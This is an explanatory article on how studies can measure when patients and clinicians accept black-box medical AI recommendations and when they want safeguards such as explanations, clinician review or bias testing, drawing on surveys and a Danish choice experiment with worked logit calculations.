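# When patients and clinicians accept black-box AI recommendations and when they want an additional safeguard: how studies can find out

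## What a black-box recommendation is and which safeguards people may ask for

A medical AI system is a black box, or opaque, when the person relying on its diagnosis or recommendation cannot follow how the system reached it. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque because they are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the network's outputs match the labels on past cases, without anyone writing medical rules into it. The resulting formula often works very well, but nobody can read it as a chain of reasons. Some patients and clinicians accept the output of such a system as it stands. Others want a safeguard, meaning anything added to the output that makes it safer to rely on or easier to justify, such as a doctor's check or an official approval.

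A patient photographs a rash on her elbow, and an AI system gives a one-word diagnosis, psoriasis. She cannot tell whether the system relied on the edge of the patch, its colour or the lighting in her bathroom. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, draw on earlier work to distinguish three possible reasons. The maker may keep the workings secret, the patient may lack the skills to follow them, or the mathematics, which weighs a great many quantities at once, may not match the way people reason. A company can publish its code and a patient can learn statistics, but neither step reduces the mismatch, which is the subject of most of the argument over medical black boxes.

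### Opaque to the patient or to the clinician

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote a definition that says the black-box problem arises when the reasons for a decision are not understandable to "the patient or those involved in the patient's care". Anyone designing a study has to consider the patient's understanding separately from that of the people providing care.

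When an AI recommendation is opaque only to the patient, the patient can rely on a clinician who understands it. If a dermatologist can see which features of a photograph produced the software's answer, and agrees with that answer, the patient can trust the dermatologist without forming a view of the software. Similarly, few people could say how a laboratory measures the potassium in their blood, but they rely on a doctor who knows what the number means and when to doubt it.

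When a recommendation is opaque to the clinician, the patient cannot rely on the clinician's understanding of it. Lim and colleagues open with a seriously ill patient whose doctor types the symptoms into a computer and reports that an AI model recommends exploratory surgery. The patient asks how the model reached that recommendation. Neither the doctor nor the designers can explain it, and the doctor knows only that the model is at least as accurate as the best doctors. Her endorsement therefore adds little to the accuracy figures, and both she and the patient have to trust the system itself. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that trust here can only mean counting on the system's reliability, because a fuller kind of trust depends on motives, which a program does not have.

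The phrases "an AI whose reasoning you could not follow" and "an AI whose reasoning your doctor could not follow" describe different situations, and a respondent may well accept one and refuse the other. If a question leaves out who cannot follow the reasoning, respondents can picture different situations.

### The safeguards and what each protects against

| Safeguard | What it adds to the bare output | What it protects against |
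|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of why the system gave this answer | An answer that rests on the wrong feature, such as the lighting |
| Clinician review | A doctor checks the output and can change or reject it | Errors that a trained eye or knowledge of the patient can catch |
| Named responsible person | Somebody answers for the decision | Harm for which nobody answers |
| Regulatory approval or certification | An outside body examines the maker's evidence | Unsafe products and inflated claims |
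| Local testing | The clinic tries the system on its own patients | A system that works elsewhere and fails here |
| Bias testing | Somebody compares error rates between groups | A good average that hides poor results for, say, darker skin |
| Disclosure and consent | The patient learns that AI is involved and can refuse it | Use of AI behind the patient's back |
| Second opinion or appeal | Another doctor or system judges the case afresh, or the patient contests the result | One unchecked error that becomes final |

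These safeguards do different jobs. Approval, local testing and bias testing assess the system as a whole, not its answer about one patient's rash. An explanation, a review or a second opinion concerns the single case. Naming a responsible person settles who answers for the decision, and consent settles who gets to make it, but these may not make the answer any more likely to be right. The reason someone asks for a safeguard therefore matters. A person who wants an explanation because she thinks she is owed one will not accept test results instead, but a person who wants one because she fears bias might be content with a bias test. Lim and colleagues argue that one can test reliability and fairness without knowing how a model works, by comparing a large enough set of its outputs with existing data. The person who fears bias may even be better off with such a test. Lim and colleagues cite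 a study in which models learned to detect a patient's race from medical images such as X-rays, which trained professionals could not do, and a doctor reading an explanation could easily miss an influence like that.

"Explanation" can also mean several things. Some models, such as a short linear formula, are simple enough to read directly, and Lim and colleagues reserve the word "interpretable" for these. For other models, developers add a method that explains the output afterwards, usually called a post hoc explanation. In the examples Hatherley and colleagues describe, the system may report how uncertain its output is, show the most similar case it can find, or lay a mask over the image to mark the areas that counted most. If the mask highlights the border of a patient's rash, it does not tell the dermatologist what about the border mattered, and Holm reports the worry that clinicians will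 assume it was whatever they themselves find significant there. Hatherley and colleagues add that explaining why a system reached an answer differs from justifying it, which means showing that the answer is a good one. A highlighted area gives a physician who disagrees with the output little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* grants that these methods only approximate what happens inside the system but holds that even an approximation can help clinicians understand it, make clinician and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. In a questionnaire, the phrase "with an explanation" therefore means little unless respondents see the explanation.

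Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made black-box recommendations harder to describe. A language model asked about the rash will diagnose psoriasis and give reasons, such as well-defined plaques, silvery scale and a typical site. But the reasons are also generated text, and nothing guarantees that they reflect the computation that produced the diagnosis. Holm discusses the objection that explanations produced afterwards are rationales and not necessarily the actual reasons. He also expects that adding natural-language text to heat maps will make them easier to interpret. Such text can help the reader even if it doesn't accurately describe how the system reached its answer. A recommendation can therefore be a black box even when it comes with reasons, and a respondent who has used a chatbot may not recognise "gives no reasons" as a description of any AI she knows. Researchers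 have to state whether the reasons shown are the ones that produced the answer.

The value of clinician review depends on what the clinician can check. A dermatologist can look at a patient's elbow and form her own opinion even if the software is opaque, but she has no comparable way to check a predicted risk of death within a year. People also tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is called automation bias and grows when time is short.

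The law requires some of these safeguards, but different ones in Europe and the United States. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision, but only for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. A rash reader that needs outside certification as a medical device is high-risk because it is a regulated product, so Article 14 covers it but Article 86, as worded, does not. The duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for medical devices and other products, as the National Law Review reports.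 AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notices from a Slovenian regulator and a law firm, both give start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the United States, giving professionals a basis they can review can help exempt software from device regulation, but it is not a general condition of use. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, excludes software from the definition of a medical device only if the software analyses no medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, makes recommendations to a health professional, and enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The rash reader does not qualify because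 FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, and addressing the patient directly would also disqualify it. It therefore remains a device under FDA oversight, and the guidance does not make an explanation a condition of its use.

### Whether good evidence is enough

Holm names two positions on whether clinicians may use a well-tested AI system that nobody can explain. On the Validation View, a clinician may use the system's output once the system has passed the tests that medicine sets for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have an explanation that enables her to understand why the system gave that output.

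Defenders of the Validation View rely mainly on a comparison with drugs. Two of the examples that Hatherley and colleagues collect from them are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and lithium, which they have given to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. The justification for using these drugs was evidence that patients got better, ideally from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. It is hard to see why a program should have to meet a higher standard than a drug. A second argument is that if opaque systems are more accurate, insisting on explanations means more missed diagnoses. Hatherley and colleagues set out to answer the charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

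The comparison with lithium is good, though not perfect. A doctor cannot tell from an AI's high average accuracy whether it has misread a particular photograph, just as she cannot tell from a trial average which patient will respond to lithium. The main difference seems to be that she can watch whether lithium is helping and stop it if not, whereas a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for a long time.

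Holm's case for the Explanation View rests on shared decision-making, the ideal that clinician and patient weigh the options together using shared information. He borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first, with a list of expected side effects. The clinician can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it ranked this operation above the alternatives, which she needs to know in order to decide. The example supports his case well because any such ranking has to weigh survival against what the patient would lose, and neither of them can see how the system did so. The case is weaker for the rash, because naming the disease involves no comparable trade-off. Holm concedes that validated accuracy may be enough for some decisions but argues that shared decisions require more. *On the practical,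 ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

Lim and colleagues argue only that explanations let doctors learn, not that explanations are necessary, and this weaker claim is easier to accept. In their example, a doctor favours treatment X, but the model recommends Y and shows that the patient's ethnicity counted towards this. She looks into it and finds a genetic disposition that she had overlooked. In another case, she might find that the model had made a rare mistake. With an opaque model, she could also have come to choose Y, but only by deferring to the model.

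Hatherley and colleagues consider what clinicians will do, not only what they may do, because an accurate system helps nobody if clinicians avoid it. Suppose clinicians working alone get 80 diagnoses in 100 right, a black box gets 95 right and an interpretable system 90, and anyone who uses a system follows it. If half of the clinicians use the black box, the average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5. If nine in ten use the interpretable system, it is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89. The less accurate system therefore leads to more correct diagnoses, as long as fewer than 60 per cent of clinicians would use the black box. Hatherley and colleagues say that this argument holds even if the clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is mere prejudice, provided it is widespread enough. They also think the preference may be justified, because better diagnostic accuracy does not automatically mean better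 health for patients, and they note that some researchers doubt whether interpretable models need be less accurate. The argument gives designers a reason to build what clinicians will use today, but that reason may weaken, since a prejudice can fade with experience.

Surveys cannot show which of the two views is right. Even if nine in ten patients demanded an explanation, a defender of the Validation View could answer that they were mistaken, just as patients in 1950 would have been mistaken to refuse aspirin because its mechanism was unknown. A preference for a safeguard also does not show that the safeguard improves care. Showing that requires trials and experiments on decisions.

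But both sides rely on claims about people, and surveys can test those. Holm quotes the remark that it is "hard to imagine a person who would feel comfortable in blindly agreeing" with a system when the stakes are high. A survey could estimate how many people would feel comfortable doing so. A study could also estimate the uptake figures in the example above, at least as stated intentions. Preferences bear more directly on shared decision-making, which is supposed to give each patient what they need for an informed choice, because patients differ in what they need. If a patient with breast cancer says she does not want to know why the system ranked the operations as it did, it is not obvious that her clinician still needs the explanation on her behalf. Someone could reply that patients are owed some information whether or not they ask for it. A respondent who would waive an explanation for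 herself may still think that others should get one, so a questionnaire needs to cover both.

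## Deciding what counts as acceptance and as a demand for a safeguard

Acceptance means that a person is willing to have an AI output used in a decision about them or, if they are a clinician, in a decision they make. A patient may want an explanation and still accept a diagnosis that comes without one. Researchers can measure acceptance by asking people or by observing what they do, and there are several ways to do each. The choice matters because the same people can seem content with black-box AI on one measure and hostile to it on another.

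### Four positions that surveys often merge

Suppose the maker of the rash reader is considering adding an explanation to its one-word diagnosis as a safeguard. Some patients will accept the diagnosis without the safeguard, and others only with it. Some will refuse it in either case, perhaps because they want a person to look at their skin. The rest will have no settled view, especially if they have only just heard of the system.

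To tell these people apart, researchers need to ask at least whether the respondent would use the system as it is and whether she would use it with the explanation. Someone who answers yes to both accepts the system without the explanation. Someone who answers no and then yes accepts it only with the safeguard, and someone who answers no twice refuses it either way. Respondents also need a "don't know" option, and repeating the questions later will reveal more people with no settled view, because their answers will change. A few respondents will accept the system without the explanation but refuse it with one. Some of them will have misread the question, but others may mean it, such as a patient who would rather not read about the signs of cancer in her mole.

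A survey that asks only one of these questions combines groups whose differences matter to the system's maker. If researchers ask only whether patients would accept the system without a safeguard, those who say no include some who would accept it with an explanation and others who would refuse it whatever was added. If researchers ask only whether patients want an explanation, those who say yes include some who insist on one and others who would be happy without one but would take it if they gave up nothing for it.

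The table shows an invented sample of 100 patients who answer four questions about the rash reader.

| Position | Patients | Call an explanation important | Choose the explained system when both are equally accurate | Would wait three days for the explanation | Would use the system without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without a safeguard | 55 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 55 |
| Accepts only with one | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
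| Refuses in either case | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| No settled view | 15 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 70 | 28 | 55 |

A researcher could truthfully report that most patients want explanations (79 per cent) or that most accept black boxes (55 per cent), but only 20 patients make the explanation a condition. In the choice between two systems, seven people who would use neither count as supporters of the explained one. If the last question had no "don't know" option, the 15 patients without a settled view would have to say yes or no, and the share accepting the black box could be anywhere from 55 to 70 per cent.

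Including or excluding the undecided can make as much difference in real data. Isbanner, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022), in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, asked Australians in March 2020 whether they supported the development of AI. Support was 60.3 per cent of the whole sample, 63.1 per cent without the people who answered "don't know", and 81.8 per cent without the neutral answers as well. On hospital algorithms whose recommendations physicians cannot explain, 29.1 per cent were in favour and 41.6 per cent against. Neither side had a majority of the whole sample, but about 59 per cent of those who took a side were against. Reporting the undecided separately is safest.

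### Ratings of importance or comfort

The weakest measure is a rating, in which respondents say how important a safeguard is to them or how comfortable they would be with an AI system. Respondents give up nothing by calling a safeguard very important, so nearly every safeguard scores high. When Isbanner and colleagues asked people to rate seven features of medical AI, including an explanation, speed, human contact and fair treatment, respondents rated all seven as important. Clinicians answer similarly. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, an evaluation in Kenya, 26 of 33 health workers rated human oversight of AI recommendations as extremely or very important. High ratings were to be expected, because the rating did not oblige anyone to do the overseeing.

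Ratings can still show which features people consider more important. The Australians rated accuracy highest and cost savings lowest. If people rate a safeguard low even when they would give up nothing for it, it is probably not worth a larger study. But ratings cannot show how much of one feature people would give up for another. Someone who gives accuracy five points and an explanation four might choose either a more accurate system or one that explains its recommendations, depending on the difference in accuracy.

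Ratings of comfort and trust also depend on what respondents compare the AI with. According to The ASCO Post's *Survey Finds Most People Trust Physicians More Than AI*, only 15 per cent of 10,035 respondents trusted AI to provide a diagnosis as much as or more than a human professional. A subsample of 713 who read about one AI tool for diagnosing cervical cancer rated its potential fairly high and found it fairly exciting. These results are compatible because respondents compared AI with a doctor in the first question but judged a promising tool by itself in the second. Neither result shows whether they would use the AI.

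The choice of measure can change whether a safeguard appears to work, even within one experiment. In *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, participants responded to a diagnosis from a human provider, an AI provider, or the two together. Their willingness to use the service differed only between the human and the AI. A researcher who measured only willingness would have found no difference between the combined service and the human one, and might have concluded that clinician review is a sufficient safeguard. But participants trusted the combined service less than the human alone, and they were more likely to seek a second opinion after using it.

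### Menus of human control

In a menu question, respondents choose one of several ways to divide a decision between a human and an AI. This takes more thought than a rating because choosing one arrangement means rejecting the others.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, used a menu of this kind in Switzerland. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, with the launch of ChatGPT in between, and weighted both samples to match the adult population. Respondents considered seven decisions, one of which was a diagnosis based on a patient's medical data. For each decision they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make it. They then chose the best way to make it from four options:

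- an AI alone
- an AI, with a human who always checks the decision and intervenes if necessary
- a human, with advice from an AI
- a human alone, without any AI

They could also say they did not know. Acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis fell between the two waves, though much more in some groups than in others. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable).

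| Group | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |

The fall among French speakers was statistically significant, but the falls among men and German speakers were not. Answers to the menu moved in the same direction. Among people with only a general education, the share who wanted a human to diagnose without AI rose from 17.6 to 30.9 per cent.

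The design cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of this, because much else happened in those seventeen months. Respondents may also have pictured something quite different in the second wave. Both waves used the same definition of AI, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but by the second wave 45 per cent of respondents had tried ChatGPT. That wave is now three years old, so it is better evidence of how quickly such answers change than of what Swiss people think today.

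Across all seven decisions in 2023, 52 per cent of the ratings were on the unacceptable side, but only 26 per cent of the same people's menu answers were for a human alone. At least a quarter of the answers must therefore have come from people who rejected a decision by AI but still wanted AI involved. The rating did not distinguish these people, who accept AI only with human control, from those who refuse it altogether, but the menu did.

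Asking people to pick the best option from a list cannot show which other options they would accept. Baumann and colleagues asked for the optimal arrangement, and someone who thinks a doctor with AI advice is optimal may still be ready to use an AI alone at midnight when there is nobody else to ask. Respondents who are unsure may also choose the middle options, which sound reasonable and all combine a human with an AI. None of the four options specifies whether anyone can follow the AI's reasoning, which limits what the answers can show about black boxes. A person who wants a doctor in charge may want that just as much when the AI is transparent.

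### Forced choices between systems

In a well-designed forced choice, respondents pick one of two systems, each of which is better in one respect. The largest example is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff handed out the forms and displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, and about half of the completed forms came from radiology departments. The sample therefore consists of patients who were willing and able to fill in a form, and Busch and colleagues warn against treating it as representative of the general population.

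Patients had to imagine an AI making a diagnosis and say whether they preferred "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path or "a higher accuracy" with an incomprehensible one. Of those who answered, 70.2 per cent chose the comprehensible system and 29.8 per cent the more accurate one. This is better evidence than a rating, because patients who wanted to understand the decision had to give up some accuracy. Busch and colleagues describe the sacrifice as slight, but the patients saw no figures, so we don't know how much accuracy they thought they were giving up. One patient may have pictured 95 per cent against 96, and another 80 against 95.

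Busch and colleagues also call this preference considerably stronger than the one in an earlier US survey. But the US figure was the share of patients who felt uncomfortable with an accurate diagnosis without an explanation. A person can prefer an explained diagnosis and still be comfortable without one, so the results may differ because the surveys measured different things, not because the patients had different views.

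The same questionnaire asked respondents who should make a diagnosis if the AI was about as accurate as doctors. Most (72.9 per cent) wanted physicians and AI to make it together, with the physician having the final say. Another 13.6 per cent wanted the two to have equal authority and 2.5 per cent wanted the AI to have the final say, while 6.6 per cent chose physicians alone and 4.4 per cent the AI alone. Because a patient who gives up the physician gets no extra accuracy in return, the 4.4 per cent is weak evidence of how many would accept an AI that was clearly better than a physician. Nearly ten times as many, 42.9 per cent, agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them.

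Trust varied a good deal with health. Of the patients in very good health, 50.4 per cent would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0 per cent of those in very poor health, a group of only about 200. More than half of the patients in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, against 7 per cent of those in very good health. Views also varied with knowledge of AI. Among self-described experts, 83.3 per cent had a positive view, compared with 38.0 per cent of patients who had never heard of AI. Busch and colleagues also report that 91.4 per cent of the experts would trust AI with a vital decision, but this number looks wrong, because their odds ratio of 2.06 for experts against people with no knowledge would put it nearer to 54 per cent.

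By contrast, patients who liked AI and patients who distrusted it preferred the comprehensible system to much the same degree, which suggests that the forced choice did not measure acceptance. Patients who would refuse both systems, like the seven refusers in the invented sample, still had to pick one.

Questions without a neutral option also hide undecided respondents. About a third of the patients were neutral about AI in medicine, while 57.6 per cent were positive and 10 per cent negative. When they had to choose between facilities that use AI and facilities that don't, 71.4 per cent preferred those with AI and 28.6 per cent those without. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients take AI as a sign of a modern hospital. That may be right, but neutral patients also had to choose, so the 71.4 per cent may include some who had no real preference.

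### The switching point

A forced choice is much more useful when researchers state how accurate each system is and vary the gap. They can then look for the switching point, which is the accuracy advantage at which a person is indifferent between a system without a given safeguard and a less accurate one with it. Suppose an AI system that diagnoses rashes explains its answers and is right 85 times in 100. A patient prefers it to a black box that is right 86 times in 100, but prefers the black box if it is right 95 times. If she is indifferent when the black box is right 90 times, her switching point for an explanation is 5 percentage points.

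A patient who cares only about accuracy has a switching point of zero, and one who would never use an unexplained system has no switching point, because no gain in accuracy would persuade her. Another patient may accept the black box if there is nothing else and still have a high switching point, because she would give up several points of accuracy for an explanation if she had the choice. Researchers may therefore need to measure separately whether people accept a system and how much they value a safeguard. The switching point also depends on the safeguard and the situation. The same patient might give up more accuracy for a dermatologist's review, or none if the rash could be melanoma.

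Researchers also must specify which kind of error they mean. Busch and colleagues found that 46.5 per cent of patients preferred an AI that almost never misses a diagnosis but often gives false alarms, while 36.3 per cent preferred one that almost never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis. A patient who mainly fears a missed cancer may care little about five extra percentage points of accuracy if they all come from fewer false alarms.

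### Safeguards that cost something, and reliance on actual advice

Participants lose nothing real when they give up hypothetical accuracy, so a stronger test makes them give up their own time or money for the safeguard. For example, patients who have sent a photograph to the rash reader could choose between getting its diagnosis at once and waiting three days for a dermatologist to check it. Or participants could receive £20 and be free to spend some of it on the check. If researchers assign different prices at random, they can see how quickly demand falls as the price rises. If 60 per cent of patients ask for the check when it is free, 35 per cent when it costs £5 and 10 per cent when it costs £15, then most want the check but few want it enough to pay £15.

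If a patient pays £15 or waits three days for a dermatologist to check an AI diagnosis, the check is worth at least that much to her. She might still accept the diagnosis without it, so researchers should also ask what she would do if no dermatologist were available. A refusal to pay is harder to interpret. The patient may trust the AI, but she may also find £15 a lot of money or plan to see her own doctor anyway. A refusal to wait is also ambiguous, since three days is a long time for someone whose rash keeps her awake. If the payment or wait is hypothetical, her answer is not much more informative than a rating.

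The strongest evidence that people accept an output is reliance, meaning that they act on it. For example, a clinician changes her diagnosis after seeing the AI's, or a patient cancels an appointment because the system classified his mole as harmless. But reliance doesn't show why they acted. The clinician may have been short of time or afraid of having to justify departing from the advice, and she can regularly follow a black box while still wanting an explanation. More reliance is also not always better, since acting on wrong advice is a failure, and researchers can only recognise it if they know which advice was wrong. Researchers who measure reliance therefore still need to ask the two questions about acceptance, preferably before participants see any advice.

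Reliance on AI in one setting may also be weak evidence of acceptance in another. In an Ohio State University poll of 1,007 American adults in January 2026, 42 per cent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024 (Becker's, *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises*, 2026). Yet 51 per cent had used AI to make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional (AuntMinnie, *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*). So at least 9 per cent had done so without being open to AI in their care. These positions can be consistent, because someone who describes her symptoms to a chatbot decides when to ask and what to ignore, and she may doubt that she would have the same control when a hospital uses AI on her.

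## Measuring trade-offs with choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, called attributes. Each attribute has a set of possible values, called levels. An AI system might have the attribute "explanation", with the levels "explained" and "not explained". Researchers can use the choices to estimate how much of one attribute people would give up for another. Health economists usually call the method a discrete choice experiment, and market researchers call it choice-based conjoint analysis.

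Choice experiments can show large differences in importance between attributes that people rate almost equally. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, doctors rated seven considerations, each of which received between 12.6 and 15.8 per cent of the total importance. Drug efficacy ranked first, just ahead of safety for the fetus. When doctors chose between hypothetical prescriptions, safety for the fetus accounted for 71 per cent of the total importance and drug efficacy for less than 6 per cent.

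### Finding the attributes and setting the levels

Researchers first have to find out which attributes matter to respondents. In their tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021) recommend a literature review followed by interviews or similar qualitative work. They advise using fewer than ten attributes, and usually five to seven, because respondents must keep them all in mind. For their own experiment on apps that help people stop smoking, they cut 14 candidate attributes to 5.

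Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, applied the method to medical AI in Denmark. In September 2019 they held two focus groups of five or six people, each lasting about two hours, in which participants discussed two scenarios with AI making decisions in health care. From these discussions and the literature they took six attributes:

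- whether the AI makes diagnoses or plans treatment
- how well its decision can be explained
- how well it performs
- who is responsible for the final decision
- whether anyone has tested it for discrimination
- how severe the diseases are for which hospitals use it

The moderators had asked the groups how important explanations would be if they made the AI less accurate, so explanation and performance were likely to be on the list whatever the participants thought of them.

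*Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* points out that levels have to be realistic but also far enough apart that people sometimes switch from one option to another. In an example from Szinay and colleagues, hardly anyone cares whether an app has 4.8 stars or 4.7, but the difference between 4.8 and 4.0 may affect which app people choose. If every AI system in a study is right between 94 and 95 per cent of the time, respondents may ignore accuracy, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that people don't care about it.

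Ploug and colleagues described performance as equally good as a physician's, somewhat better or significantly better. An explanation could be as good as a physician's, less good or missing. The other four attributes had two levels each. The levels for responsibility were "physician responsible for decision" and "system responsible for decision". This contrast is not entirely clear, because a doctor can be responsible for a decision she never checked, or check one for which the hospital is responsible. Many respondents probably pictured a doctor who both checked the decision and was responsible for it. The attribute therefore mixes two safeguards, a named responsible person and clinician review, and a new study should separate them.

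### Building the choice sets

These attributes and levels allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 different AI systems, and nearly half a million ways to show three of them together. No respondent could judge all of these combinations, so researchers use software to select a small subset. Ploug and colleagues generated 100 versions of the questionnaire with 12 choice tasks each, and each respondent answered one version. Szinay and colleagues report that most studies use between 7 and 16 tasks, and that 18 is about as many as people can manage.

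The software selected tasks so that the systems within a task shared as few levels as possible, each level appeared about equally often, and the levels of different attributes varied independently. Independence matters most for interpreting the results, because if every system that offered an explanation also had a doctor in charge, nobody could tell whether people chose these systems for the explanation or for the doctor.

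Here is a task built from the study's levels. It leaves out the type of decision and the severity of disease, which made little difference.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's | Less good than a doctor's | None |
| Performance | As good as a doctor's | Somewhat better | Significantly better |
| Responsible for the decision | The AI system | A doctor | A doctor |
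| Tested for discrimination | Yes | No | Yes |

Respondents could also answer "None of these", which the forced choice that Busch and colleagues used did not allow. People who would refuse every system could then say so. Szinay and colleagues note the drawback that a person who rejects all the options reveals nothing about how she would trade one attribute against another. A researcher can follow up by asking which system she would pick if she had to, so that the first answer measures acceptance and the second measures the trade-off.

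Ploug and colleagues published no estimate for the "None of these" option. They conclude that people will find AI acceptable if it performs at least as well as physicians, it has been tested for discrimination, its decisions can be explained as well as a physician's, and a physician is ultimately responsible. Their published estimates show that people prefer such a system to the alternatives, but not how many would accept it.

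The text before the tasks could also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that AI systems are quite good at diagnosis but sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly, and that their output can be difficult to explain. Ploug and colleagues think the risk that this biased the answers is low but cannot rule it out. The text may have drawn attention to explanations and bias testing, but it can hardly account for the weight respondents gave to responsibility, because it did not mention who would be responsible.

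### From choices to part-worth utilities

Researchers usually analyse the choices with the random-utility model, which Gonzalez (2019) sets out for medical studies in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*. The model gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the person choosing, and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest utility. Each attribute level contributes an amount called its part-worth utility. The model adds these amounts together, plus a random part that covers everything the researcher has not measured, such as a hasty reading or a bad experience with a doctor.

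Because the random part can tip the choice, the model predicts probabilities. Let a be the sum of the part-worths for system A, and b the sum for system B. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula turns each system's utility into a positive number, and the probability of choosing A is A's share of the total. This probability depends only on the difference between a and b. It is 50 per cent if they are equal, 73 per cent if a is greater by 1, and 88 per cent if a is greater by 2. A third system adds a third term to the bottom of the fraction.

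A researcher knows which choices people made and looks for part-worths that fit them. Ploug and colleagues received complete questionnaires from 1,027 people, 61.2 per cent of those they invited. Each person made 12 choices, for a total of 12,324. The researchers used hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each respondent's part-worths by combining that person's 12 answers with the pattern in the whole sample. The table gives the average part-worths. The range is the best level's part-worth minus the worst level's.

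| Attribute | Best level | Middle level | Worst level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician: 1.900 | | AI system: −1.900 | 3.800 |
| Explanation | As good as a physician's: 1.106 | Less good: −0.270 | None: −0.836 | 1.942 |
| Discrimination | Tested: 0.602 | | Not tested: −0.602 | 1.204 |
| Performance | Significantly better: 0.267 | Somewhat better: 0.052 | Equally good: −0.319 | 0.586 |
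| Type of decision | Diagnosis: 0.123 | | Treatment planning: −0.123 | 0.246 |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only: 0.060 | | Less and very severe: −0.060 | 0.120 |

*Appendix A*, from a manual by Sawtooth Software, which made the software Ploug and colleagues used, explains that part-worths of this kind sum to zero within each attribute, so some level has to be negative even if people like every level. The −0.319 for equal performance means only that Danes prefer an AI that is better than a physician to one that is as good, not that they object to the latter. For the same reason, one cannot compare a single level of one attribute with a single level of another, but one can compare differences, such as the gain from better performance with the loss of an explanation.

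If the published values are on the logit scale, they also predict what a person with average part-worths would choose in the made-up task. The part-worths add up to −0.511 for System A, 1.080 for B and 1.933 for C. Leaving "None of these" aside, her probability of choosing each system would be 6 per cent for A, 28 per cent for B and 66 per cent for C. C is the most likely choice even though it is a black box, because a doctor is responsible for its decisions and somebody has tested it for discrimination. So people who care a good deal about explanations can still choose an unexplained system over an explained one.

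### What better performance can make up for

Suppose a developer can raise an AI system's performance from equal to a physician's to significantly better, but only by making something else worse. The improvement is worth 0.267 − (−0.319) = 0.586. The table compares this gain with the possible losses.

| What gets worse | Loss | Gain of 0.586 minus the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A less good explanation disappears | 0.566 | +0.020 |
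| Nobody tests for discrimination | 1.204 | −0.618 |
| A full explanation becomes less good | 1.376 | −0.790 |
| A full explanation disappears | 1.942 | −1.356 |
| The AI system is responsible instead of a physician | 3.800 | −3.214 |

The better performance only just makes up for losing an explanation that was already worse than a physician's, and the margin of 0.020 is so small that it is best read as a tie. It doesn't make up for any other loss in the table. Going from a full explanation to a less good one matters more than twice as much as going from a less good one to none. If that is right, developers will gain little by adding a poor explanation to a black box. But "less good than a physician's" could mean a vague sentence or a fairly informative one, and respondents had to decide for themselves which it meant.

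The full range for responsibility (3.800) is slightly larger than the ranges for explanation, discrimination testing and performance combined (3.732). A system that is untested, unexplained and no better than a physician, but for which a physician is responsible, therefore scores about the same as one that is tested, fully explained and significantly better, but for which the AI system itself is responsible.

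That sum is correct only if an explanation is worth the same whether or not a physician is responsible. Someone might want an explanation mainly when no physician is responsible. Researchers can check this by estimating interactions, meaning the extra effect of two levels occurring together, but they have to plan for it when they build the choice sets. Like most researchers, Szinay and colleagues left interactions out of their experiment.

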